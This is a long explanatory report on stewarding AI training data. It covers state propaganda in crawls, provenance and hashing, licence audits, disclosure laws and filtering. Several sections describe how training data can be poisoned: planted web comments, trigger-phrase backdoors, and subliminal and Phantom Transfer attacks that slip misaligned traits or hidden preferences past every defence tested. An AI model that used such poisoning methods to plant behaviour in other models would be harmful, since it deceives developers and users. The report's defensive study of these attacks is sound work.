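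State media, both controlled and independent, supplied only 0.36% of all English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying these totals by each group's share shows that controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% of English pages to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. Controlled outlets' share of state-media pages therefore grew mainly because independent outlets nearly disappeared from the data. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp shift after mid-2024 to publishers that began to refuse crawlers. The exact percentages depend on how outlets are labelled, and the team applied its 2025 labels to every year. With labels from 2022, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%.

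State media supplies a much larger share of the pages in some smaller languages. It accounts for 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, with more than half of that share coming from controlled outlets, and 6.8% of the Khmer pages, mostly from controlled outlets. The share in Māori is also 6.8%, but all of it comes from independent broadcasters.

The best evidence that such text can change a model is an experiment by Waight and colleagues (2026), which Li and colleagues summarise. Waight's team found Chinese state-coordinated media in multilingual training data, and further pretraining on that media made models more favourable to the Chinese government.

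### Whether chatbots learn propaganda or look it up

Much of the alarm about the Pravda network comes from tests of chatbots. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites a count of more than 3.6 million articles published by the network in 2024. NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of responses, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no answer in 18.22%, according to Gizmodo's *Russia Is Grooming Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources*.

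Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got much lower figures than NewsGuard had a month earlier. Working from two countries, they put each of 13 prompts to four chatbots several times and collected 416 answers. Of these, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, but only four answers cited one in support of a false claim. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, for not publishing the full set, and for counting some answers as failures even though they had flagged a claim as disinformation.

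The researchers attribute the remaining cases to data voids, subjects that reliable sources barely cover. Almost all the Pravda citations appeared in answers to very specific questions, such as ones about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia, where a search may find little else. They argue that if the network had changed the models through training, its sites should also have appeared in answers to broader questions.

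This is good evidence about search but weaker evidence about training. A chatbot that links to an article has usually found it by searching, whereas a model that learned a claim in training might repeat it without a link. The test also took place in April 2025, when few models could have trained on many of the network's pages. DFRLab's test of Llama a year later had the same limitation.

Retrieval certainly affects models' answers. When Li and colleagues gave models articles from a country's state media before asking about territorial disputes, the answers moved towards that country's claims, and moved most when the articles were in English. Researchers quoted in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) said that chatbots were still citing propaganda from a Russian outlet under EU sanctions in July 2026.

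Search therefore explains most of what researchers have measured in chatbots' answers. There is reasonably good evidence that training on large, established state media can shift a model, but no comparable evidence yet for Pravda. Cleaning a training dataset would not stop chatbots from finding propaganda when they search.

### Whose values count as distorted

The labels that Li and colleagues use put Russia's RT, Qatar's Al Jazeera and, since a reclassification in 2025, the US government's Voice of America in the same *controlled* category, though few developers would want to treat all three alike.

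*TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, defends special filtering of Russian-language data. Russian law effectively makes it a crime to dissent publicly from the state's position on LGBT rights, so Russian web text overrepresents that position compared with what people would write freely. This is a good argument because it depends on how the text was produced and does not require the developer to settle every political dispute. But the filter could also remove text by Russian speakers outside Russia, and a developer who shares the Russian government's views would call the filter itself the distortion. If distortion is measured against the developer's intention, both developers are right about their own models.

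Factual accuracy offers some common ground, since an invented story about a biological laboratory is false no matter who trains on it. But many disputes are about emphasis. Russian media stress who controls Crimea, while Ukrainian media stress whose territory it is under international law. A model could learn either emphasis without learning anything false.

Even accurate articles can mislead a model. *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (2025) compares six models' ratings of 180 countries with the World Press Freedom Index. The models generally rated press freedom lower than the index did, and the gap was largest for freer countries. A likely reason is that journalists in free countries report their own governments' attacks on the press, while censored journalists can't. The study relies on a single index and did not test this explanation by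 training models. If the explanation is right, a steward could not fix the problem by removing inaccurate articles.

### Removing content or outweighing it

Removing text from the training data is attractive when the text is false or exists only because a government suppressed the alternatives. Removal also helps developers who lack the money to correct a model later. But in the Tice experiment, a model trained without a tenth of the data was only four points better than the unfiltered model after post-training, and much of the removed text was ordinary discussion of AI.

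A model also needs some knowledge of bad behaviour to recognise it. Tice and colleagues cite research in which models trained on some toxic text became safer because they had learned what to avoid. Someone who wants help identifying propaganda or studying AI risks would be badly served by a model trained on no text about either. Removal does even more harm in small languages. Dropping controlled outlets would remove about a tenth of the Uyghur pages, along with much ordinary vocabulary and local news.

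The objection that removal suppresses speech is partly right. Leaving an article out of a dataset does not stop anyone from publishing or reading it. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that if stories about AI prove harmful, developers should clean their data rather than ask authors to stop writing them. But as more people get their information from chatbots, a viewpoint missing from the training data will reach fewer of them. This matters most when a few widely used datasets all omit the same material. Alyukov and colleagues add that panic about disinformation can itself reduce trust in reliable news and increase support for repressive policies.

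Adding better material avoids most of these losses, and in the Tice experiment it worked far better than removal. But someone has to decide what the added documents will promote, and Tice and colleagues acknowledge that people with bad aims could use the same method. A government, for example, could present its own campaign as a correction. Real independent journalism is a safer way to correct an imbalance than millions of synthetic documents. Much of the recent imbalance in English arose because independent publishers left, so a steward could start by offering them terms on which they would return.

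For a dataset that many developers share, labels are often better than either remedy. Li and colleagues published their collection with labels for seven levels of state control, so a chatbot developer can leave out the most controlled outlets while a propaganda researcher keeps them. Labels do little for developers who never look at them, so the steward's default settings still matter.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

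Labels, removal and counterweights all depend on someone recognising the content. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a case where nobody could. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only the plain lists of numbers and fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the original model, on them. After this training, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

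Harmful traits passed on in the same way. The researchers used a teacher model that behaved badly in general and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the teacher's data. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, while students of a normal teacher almost never did. When the researchers asked language models to look for traces of a trait in the data, the models could not reliably find any.

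The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers carry no hidden message that any reader could decode. Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps to explain this. Suppose the teacher's parameters, or weights, differ from the shared starting model's by a small change Δ. On any prompt, its output then differs from the student's by roughly JΔ, where J records how the output responds to each weight. A small training step that makes the student imitate that output moves its weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is:

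Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

To a first approximation, training the student to imitate the teacher cannot move it away from the teacher, and usually moves it closer, whatever the prompts are about, because a square is never negative. The argument holds only if the two models share a starting point, because the same weights have different functions in unrelated models.

These were fine-tuning experiments in which all the data came from one teacher. A web crawl mixes text from many people and models, which should weaken the effect considerably. Shared collections of model-written examples are more exposed, because developers often use them to fine-tune models from the same family. A reviewer could read every item in such a collection and find nothing wrong, yet the data could still pass on a harmful trait. To judge the risk, a developer would need to know which model wrote each item and how that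 model behaves.

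## Tracking where data came from and whether it has changed

A developer cannot tell which model generated a list of numbers by reading the list, so there has to be a record of its source. That record is part of the dataset's provenance, which covers where each item came from, under what terms, and what people have done to it since. Detecting whether a file has changed is largely a solved problem, but finding out who made it and how is harder because it depends on people recording this information and passing it on, which they often don't do.

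### How a hash exposes a swapped image

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. The most common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same code, and the smallest change gives a completely different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has found a practical way to make a second file that matches a given hash.

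Suppose the cycling club's website has a photograph of a bent wheel, and a steward includes its address in a list of image links. A hash protects the photograph like this:

1. The steward downloads the photograph, computes its hash and publishes the hash next to the address and caption.
2. A year later the club stops paying for its domain. Someone else buys it and puts a different picture at the same address.
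3. A developer's download program fetches the new picture and computes its hash.
4. The result differs from the published hash, so the program discards the picture.

If a downloaded image doesn't match its published hash, the developer can discard it, and the attacker gains nothing. But this only works if the download program checks the hashes. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each of two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub. Both datasets already came with hashes, but only one script per dataset could check them.

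The check also rejects a lot of good data. If the club shrinks its photograph to make the page load faster, the hash no longer matches, just as if an attacker had swapped the image. Carlini's team had a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions, a list of 3.3 million captioned images, and downloaded the images again from the same addresses in 2023. About 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who enforced the check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, though most had probably undergone only harmless edits such as resizing.

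A perceptual hash, which barely changes when someone resizes or recompresses a picture, would let the steward keep many of these images. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's. The steward could also download the images again from time to time and inspect the ones that have changed. At five seconds each, inspecting 1.8 million images would take 2,500 hours. A well-funded steward could manage that, but could not inspect all the changed images from a list of several billion links.

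Stewards could solve the problem by storing the images themselves, so that everyone downloads identical files, but they would then face the costs and legal problems that publishing links avoids.

### Signed manifests and versioned snapshots

An attacker who can edit the steward's list can replace the hashes as well as the addresses. To guard against this, the steward can publish a signed manifest, a file that lists every item in the dataset with its hash. The steward signs it with a secret digital key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the steward signed exactly that list. A developer first checks the signature, then computes the hash of each downloaded file and compares it with the manifest.

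A versioned snapshot is a frozen copy of the whole dataset with its own version number and manifest. When the steward adds or removes items, it issues a new version and keeps the old manifest, so anyone can compare the manifests to see what changed. If someone finds 250 poisoned documents in version 12, the steward can look up which earlier versions contained them, and developers who recorded which version they used can tell whether their models are affected.

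*AI Data Security* (2025) recommends most of these measures. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies advise stewards to sign the original data and to have anyone who later changes it sign the change. All changes should go into an append-only log, where people can add entries but cannot quietly delete them. Developers should verify the database's certificate before each training run, and stop and audit the data if the check fails.

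The guidance is not legally binding and is mainly for organisations that use AI in their own work, such as defence contractors. But the measures are routine in software security and cheap compared with training a model, so a steward has little excuse for leaving them out.

### Why a faithful copy can still be harmful

Provenance can show where an item came from and whether anyone has altered it since, but not that the original was true or harmless. If a planted comment was already on the cycling club's page when the crawler arrived, every later check will confirm that the dataset's copy matches the original. A Wikipedia snapshot that included a malicious edit would pass the same checks.

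The agencies acknowledge this limit when they discuss content credentials, which are signed notes attached to a picture or video to record who created it and how it was edited. The credentials help a user judge whether a picture is authentic, but they do not establish that what it shows is true.

The NSA and its partners also point out that a web crawl has no trusted original version to hash. They suggest relying on agreement between sources, such as accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This would stop someone who had bought a few expired domains. It would be less effective against an attacker who posts the same comment on thousands of sites, and it would exclude the club's own photograph if no other site had copied it.

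The agencies recommend that organisations unable to vet web-crawled data properly avoid using it until some system for establishing trust exists. A hospital building a narrow diagnostic tool could follow this advice, but a company training a general-purpose language model mostly could not, because it has no other source of comparable size.

### What a good record contains

Hashes cover alteration. To judge where an item came from, a developer needs a written record as well. For the photograph of the wheel, a good one might look like this:

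| Field | Example entry | What a developer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The address of the club's page, and the photographer's name | Find other items from the same source if one turns out to be bad |
| Date | Downloaded 14 March 2026 | Check whether the domain had already changed hands |
| Licence | Free to reuse with credit, according to the page | Decide whether the planned use is allowed |
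| Transformations | Shrunk to 512 pixels wide | Understand why the file differs from the one on the site |
| Responsible person | The member of the steward's staff who added it | Ask questions and report errors |

For text written by a model, the source entry should also name the model and its version.

Datasheets are the best-known way to document a whole dataset. In a datasheet, the makers explain why they built the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, point out that developers often combine hundreds of datasets, which makes datasheets hard to use because people have to read them one by one. They propose "data provenance cards", which hold similar information in structured fields. A program can search the cards, and a developer who merges two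 datasets can join their cards.

Croissant, a format that the industry group MLCommons released in 2024, does something similar more generally. It describes a dataset in a small text file, with standard fields for the dataset's creator, licence and version, the location and hash of each data file, and the structure of its records. A program can read this text file, then download and verify the data files automatically.

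These formats mostly describe datasets and files, however, and one file in a web dataset may contain text from thousands of authors. A crawler can log each page's address and the time it was collected, but it usually cannot identify who wrote the comments on the page. The formats also don't ensure that people fill in the fields correctly.

### How often the records are missing or wrong

Licences are a good test of whether people keep proper records, because a company that ignores one risks a lawsuit. If even licence information gets lost, less urgent details such as processing history probably get lost more often.

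The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of AI and legal experts, made the first large check of dataset licences. Mahari and colleagues traced 1,858 text datasets used for fine-tuning back to their original authors' terms, then compared those terms with what three popular hosting sites displayed. GitHub listed no licence for 72% of the datasets, Papers with Code for 70% and Hugging Face for 69%. After tracing the terms by hand, the researchers still could not find a licence for 30%.

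They also report that the sites' labels were too permissive for 16% to 29% of the datasets, depending on the site. Their figures show that these include many restricted datasets for which a site gave no licence. Wrong labels were less common but still serious. Hugging Face labelled 462 of the datasets as open to commercial use, and the researchers judged that 122 of these, about a quarter, were restricted to non-commercial or academic use. The researchers counted OpenAI's terms, which forbid using its models' output to build competing models, as a non-commercial licence. Lawyers disagree about whether those terms bind people who got the output from someone else.

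Many datasets sit on GitHub alongside the code that produced them. A common cause of the errors was that people who copied the data elsewhere assumed the code's licence covered it too.

The group's follow-up, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), audited 3,916 datasets (3,717 text, 95 speech and 104 video) and also examined the sources behind each one. Dataset licences ruled out commercial use for 21% of the text, measured in tokens, but 99.8% of the text drew on at least one source whose own terms restricted such use, often because a commercial model had written part of it. For speech the figures were 26% and 78%, and for video 33% and 99%. A developer who reads only the dataset's licence would therefore miss most of the restrictions.

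More recent audits follow the data further, into models and finished applications. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,015 datasets with permissive labels such as MIT, which allow free reuse if users keep the licence text and credit the creator. Of these datasets, 96.5% lacked the full licence text.

In *Don't Trust the Label*, much of the same team (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) then traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset on Hugging Face to a model trained on it and on to an application on GitHub. They found that 62.3% of the chains included at least one item with no declared licence. When the dataset had none, the model usually declared one anyway, so a user who checked only the model would see nothing wrong. In one example, Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT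 licence label although the rights holders had never given permission.

In chains where every item had a licence, permissive terms survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time. "Share-alike" terms, which require anything derived from the data to carry the same licence, survived 4.7% of the time. Some of those losses may be lawful, because it is not settled whether a model legally counts as a derived work. Restrictions on harmful uses were often dropped too. The licence for StarCoder, a model that writes code, prohibits certain uses, but of the 321 applications that use StarCoder and declare a licence, 314 did not carry those terms forward. A steward who writes conditions into a licence to prevent misuse should expect that most people downstream will never see them.

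A tenth of the unlicensed datasets, including ImageNet-1K and The Pile, accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model acquired a licence that its dataset lacked. Correcting the records of a few widely used datasets would therefore fix much of the problem. But this applies only to models that declare any training data, which make up just 7.1% of those on Hugging Face.

### A medical dataset that nobody had validated

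In 2019 a retired engineer gathered more than 2,900 photographs of children's faces and uploaded them to Kaggle, a Google-owned site where people share datasets. Half were labeled "autistic" and half "not autistic". Researchers used the photographs to train models that were supposed to detect autism from a child's face.

Nobody had confirmed the diagnoses, and nobody could confirm them later because the children were anonymous. It is doubtful that their families had agreed to the use of their data. According to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications*, Kaggle had removed the dataset by May 2022 for breaking its terms of service. The engineer then put it on Google Drive, and two other users posted what appeared to be copies on Kaggle.

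Questions about two papers led the publisher Springer Nature to investigate in November 2025. By then, at least 90 publications had cited some version of the dataset. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset* reports that by March 2026 the publisher had retracted 38 papers, conference proceedings and book chapters, and the engineering association IEEE had attached warnings to 25 articles. Several papers from other publishers had still not been retracted.

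The trouble was in the original photographs, so hashes would not have helped here. Better documentation might not have helped much either. The dataset's description stated that the pictures came from "websites devoted to the subject of autism", which should have been enough to put off a careful researcher. Dozens of authors and reviewers either did not read this or did not see why it mattered. Another Kaggle user raised the problems in a comment, but the engineer dismissed them.

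*Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026) describes a stricter system. Medical experts would collect the data, an independent service would certify it, and a registry would store it on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. Journals would refuse papers based on uncertified data. Felix Ritchie, who developed the Five Safes framework, supports a register of this kind. Dominy also reinterprets the framework's "safe data" question, normally about privacy, as a question about whether anyone has independently validated the data.

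Certification is the valuable part of this proposal, since it would force someone to check the diagnoses before publication. The blockchain would protect against tampering, which was not the problem. The main drawback is cost. The Manitoba Centre for Health Policy, a Canadian research centre that holds medical data, employs full-time staff to validate everything it adds, and small open collections could not afford that. One of Dominy's interviewees warns against simply restricting access to data, and gives the example of DermAtlas, an open collection of skin images that helps doctors diagnose rare conditions.

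Certification is practical for a few thousand medical photographs, and the possible harm to patients justifies the expense. But no service could do the same for the billions of web pages used to train a language model.

### What the law requires developers to disclose

The EU and California now require developers to publish some information about their training data. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. They must name the large public datasets they used and describe their other sources, such as licensed data, user data and text written by models. They must also list the web domains that supplied the most content, normally the top 10%, so a small site like the cycling club's would probably not appear.

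The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, while models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce it and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics that developers must cover in describing their training data. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate amount of data, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, when the developer collected it, how they cleaned it, and whether they used synthetic data. The law sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to sue under its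 general unfair competition law.

The company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to overturn the law days before it took effect. It argues that the law forces it to speak and to give away trade secrets. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and need only be general. In March a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case, partly because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). An appeals court heard xAI's appeal of that decision on 18 November 2026 and had not published a ruling by 28 November. Developers have to comply in the meantime.

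So far the Californian disclosures are vague. OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into broad categories, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data, and says the company began collecting around 2018. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, published by a US policy group that supports the law, argues that outsiders need disclosure to tell whether developers have removed material that could help someone build weapons, but summaries this general don't include enough detail for that.

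These disclosures would also be of little use after a poisoning attack. If a steward discovered that one snapshot contained planted documents, it would need to know which models had trained on that snapshot. The EU's summary might at least name the dataset, but neither law requires hashes or version numbers. Legislators could require developers to name the exact version of each public dataset they use. xAI would probably object, since it argues that even a partial list of sources could help its rivals decide what to collect. That worry is reasonable for data a company found or bought itself, but much weaker for datasets anyone can download.

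## Screening what enters a dataset and deciding who sets the rules

A steward who knows where a page came from, and that nobody has altered it since, may still not know whether it belongs in the dataset. The table lists the main controls a steward can apply before adding a page.

| Control | What the steward does | What it catches | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed or randomised snapshots | Copies pages at unpredictable times, or waits for corrections before releasing the copy | Malicious edits that last minutes or hours | Anything nobody corrects |
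| Source lists | Admits or blocks whole sites | Known propaganda networks and pirate libraries | Strangers' comments on approved sites |
| Quality classifiers | Scores pages by their resemblance to good examples | Spam and gibberish | Fluent falsehoods |
| Deduplication | Removes repeated pages and long passages | Mass-copied articles | Short comments on otherwise different pages |
| Targeted filters | Searches for one subject with keywords or a trained classifier | Knowledge that could help someone cause harm | Harmful text on any other subject |
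| Human review | Has people read a sample | Common faults, including slanted content that no filter looks for | A few hundred poisoned documents |

Two of these controls did little against the planted comments described earlier. Graf and colleagues found that deduplication made no difference to whether the comments survived, probably because their tool compared whole documents and each comment sat under a different article. The filters, including the quality classifier, passed 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments and 5.5% of pages with planted ones, a difference the team did not regard as significant.

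### Waiting for corrections

Carlini and colleagues propose two ways to protect Wikipedia's snapshots from well-timed malicious edits.

One way to keep malicious edits out of a Wikipedia snapshot is to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours, so that nobody can predict when a given article will be copied. Volunteers on the English Wikipedia take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism. A malicious edit would therefore be live for about a tenth of the copying period, and the snapshot would miss it about 90% of the time (1 − 2.5/24).

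The other option is to hold the snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Of the bad edits that volunteers eventually undo, half are gone within five minutes and 90% within a day. Waiting a day would therefore leave about a fifth as much of this vandalism in the snapshot as waiting five minutes.

Both methods depend on somebody noticing the edit. An attacker could choose an article that few people watch or a language with few moderators, use many accounts to keep restoring the edit, or make changes that look harmless to a human reader. Both methods still require few resources, and a steward of any moderated source should use at least one of them.

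They do much less for a web crawl. If nobody at the cycling club reads the comments, a planted comment will still be there a day or a year later. Common Crawl has no trusted moderators to consult, and honest pages change so often that a change alone is weak evidence of tampering.

Graf and colleagues suggest controls that suit comments better. A program could separate comments from the main article and filter them more strictly or drop them. It could treat pages that allow posting without an account as riskier. It could also compare successive crawls and flag text that visitors added in between.

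Dropping comments is the simplest of these and would block most of this attack, but it would also remove useful discussion, such as a reader's correction to the club's advice on bent wheels. The team did not test any of the three. Changing website software may work even better, since WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments that the team found. If WordPress required an account to comment by default, attackers would have far fewer places to post.

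### What a random sample can find

Suppose 250 of a dataset's billion documents are poisoned, the number that was enough for a simple backdoor. A random document then has a 1 in 4 million chance of being poisoned. The chance that a reviewer draws at least one in n random documents is:

P = 1 − (1 − 1/4,000,000)ⁿ

For P to reach 95%, n must be about 12 million documents. At a minute each, that is 200,000 hours of reading, or a year's work for 100 people. If they recognised only one poisoned document in ten, they would need to read about 120 million. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of AI security in health systems, reasonably calls expert screening of whole training sets impractical and prohibitively expensive.

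A steward can improve the odds of finding poison by guessing where an attacker would put it. If all the poison was in comments, and 3.4% of the billion documents had comments, as in the crawl that Graf and colleagues scanned, reviewers would need to read only about 410,000 of the pages with comments. That would take one person between three and four years, and it would find nothing if the attacker had put the poison somewhere else.

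Random sampling is much better at finding common faults than rare ones. A fault that affects 1% of documents will almost certainly turn up in a sample of 300. Articles from state-controlled media, at roughly 0.18% of English pages, would probably turn up in a sample of 1,700 if reviewers could see which outlet published each page. Human review therefore suits value-distorting content, which usually has to be fairly common to matter, but it is nearly useless against a careful poisoner.

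### Automatic filters against deliberate poison

Many medical facts are settled, which makes medical text easier to screen. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues (2025) put medical misinformation into 0.001% of a language model's training data. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks did not change. About 27% of the medical concepts in the dataset came from unmoderated web sources, where a stranger could have planted misinformation.

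Alber's team then checked the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of its warnings were correct. This protects the users of a medical chatbot but leaves the poison in the dataset. A steward could try the same check on medical documents before adding them to the dataset, though it might also flag genuine discoveries that the database did not yet contain. The check could not settle matters of opinion, such as whether Citroën makes better cars than Renault.

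*TraceGuard* (2026) reports on a filter for datasets that combine different media, such as images and text. On average, the filter removed 98.4% of the poisoned items from 19 test datasets, while three other filters averaged between 7% and 47%. *TraceGuard*'s filter also removed 5.4% of the clean items.

If the filter did as well on a billion items, an attacker who needed 250 poisoned items to get through would have to plant about 15,600. A steward with plenty of data might accept losing one clean item in twenty for that protection. But if the dataset contained only 250 poisoned items, the filter would remove 246 of them along with 54 million clean ones. Nobody could check that many removals by hand, so people whose work the filter wrongly excluded would have little chance of a proper appeal.

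Filters have done worse on the text examples used in fine-tuning. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones from a mathematics dataset, then tested three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that judged each example's quality. Most versions of these filters detected none of the poisoned examples, because the examples read like normal questions and answers.

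In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made a poisoned dataset that even a fully informed defender could not clean. They told a "teacher" model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary questions briefly. Then they deleted every answer that hinted at the target. The remaining answers looked like ordinary short replies, such as "59°" to a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit. Models fine-tuned on these answers still came to favour the target.

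The researchers tried 11 defences, and none reliably stopped the attack. In one, they gave another model a full description of the attack and had it remove anything suspicious. In another, a model reworded every answer.

In the owl experiment, the preference mostly did not pass between unrelated models, but here it did. A Llama model trained on answers from Google's Gemma favoured Ronald Reagan in 74% of tests, while one trained on clean answers never did.

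This attack is a greater threat to fine-tuning collections than to web crawls. Most of the poisoned sets that Draganov and colleagues tested contained no clean examples, and when they did add some, the effect depended on the share of examples that were poisoned. For example, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. An attacker could hardly poison that large a share of the web, but could easily upload a whole fine-tuning dataset. They recommend checking where fine-tuning data came from and also testing the finished model.

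### Rewriting the text

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test whether this removes poison, Graf and colleagues planted several kinds in pages that had already passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

Only about 1% of the crude poison, such as strings of random characters, survived. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents. Harmful answers planted with a trigger phrase attached survived 70% of the time, but the trigger survived only 6.7% of the time.

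Rewriting is therefore a fairly good defence against backdoors that depend on an exact phrase, because an attacker would need about fifteen times as many documents to get the same number of triggers through. An attacker spreading a slanted claim would need only about 1.5 times as many, and rewriting might even help them by turning a clumsy comment into encyclopedic prose.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

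Filters work better when the steward knows which subject to look for. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build a model that knew little about biological weapons. As a safe substitute for weapons material, they removed text on related biology that is fairly harmless in itself.

The team's filter had two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any training document with fewer than two of these terms passed immediately, which cleared about 92% of the collection at little cost.
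2. A small classifier, trained to tell worrying biology from ordinary biology, read the remaining documents and rejected those that scored above a threshold.

Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips and used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. A strict version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged, which was 8.42% of those in pretraining and 9.36% of those in a later, more selective stage. A looser version used the classifier in the later stage and removed 4.96% of the documents there.

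The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of the biology removed from their training data. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the removed material, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. This resistance matters most for models that anyone can download, because users can retrain them to remove other safeguards.

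Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous text supplied in the prompt, so an AI agent that can search the web may get around the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that another safeguard helped with this, but an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied text defeated every defence they tried. They also tested only one model size and relied on exam-style questions. Someone with enough good data could probably train the filtered knowledge back into the model, although collecting that data may be expensive. The team says its fine-tuning documents and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

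The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. That would help explain why removing discussion of AI improved a model's values so little.

Anthropic got a smaller effect with a different filter, which removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). The model's score on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter cut the model's margin above chance by about a third, with no significant loss on other tests. The post does not state how much data the filter removed, so its data loss is hard to compare with the 8.42% in *Deep Ignorance*.

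Chen and colleagues compared six classifiers on artificial documents, and the most accurate was a large model with written instructions. But when they added that model as a second check on real training data, the filter stopped working and the harmful score rose slightly. A steward should therefore judge a filter by training small models on the data it lets through, as well as by its accuracy on examples.

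Other results also suggest that the details of filtering matter a great deal. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of the training data for its downloadable model, gpt-oss. Yet *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a study that found one implementation of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss.

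Filters may also be removing the wrong unit of text. A long article may contain a single dangerous paragraph, and a filter that judges whole documents must keep or remove the entire article. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used a classifier to mark individual tokens, which were then either hidden from the model during training or excluded from what it learned to predict. The study used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent unfiltered model needed about a 30th.

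Rathi and Radford also found that, for the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering did less damage to knowledge of biology. Their filtered models still learned to refuse medical questions, and did so better than unfiltered ones. This eases the worry that a model must know a subject to avoid it.

All of these filters also withhold knowledge from people with good reasons to want it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument", since a vaccine laboratory that needs virology would have to train a separate model. Working with the research company AE Studio, Anthropic tested a method that confines each sensitive subject to a removable part of the model. With four subjects, one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model, because each part can be kept or deleted. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a part worked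 about as well as filtering. But some dangerous knowledge may be too closely tied to general knowledge for either method to separate them.

Both token filtering and removable parts need labels that mark the sensitive text, and a steward could supply these to every developer. But if the text contains dangerous knowledge, public labels would also help attackers find it. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to release the documents they had filtered out. A sensible compromise is to leave such text out of the open dataset and give the labelled version only to approved users. The makers of some biology models have similarly left out data on certain viruses.

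### Who decides what belongs

Someone has to set the threshold for every filter. A company that trains its own model can do this quickly, pay for good classifiers and keep its detection methods from attackers. The drawback is secrecy. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers say they filter harmful data, but none gives precise details of what it removed, how much it removed or how it checked the result. Stella Biderman, a member of the team who heads the nonprofit EleutherAI, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive".

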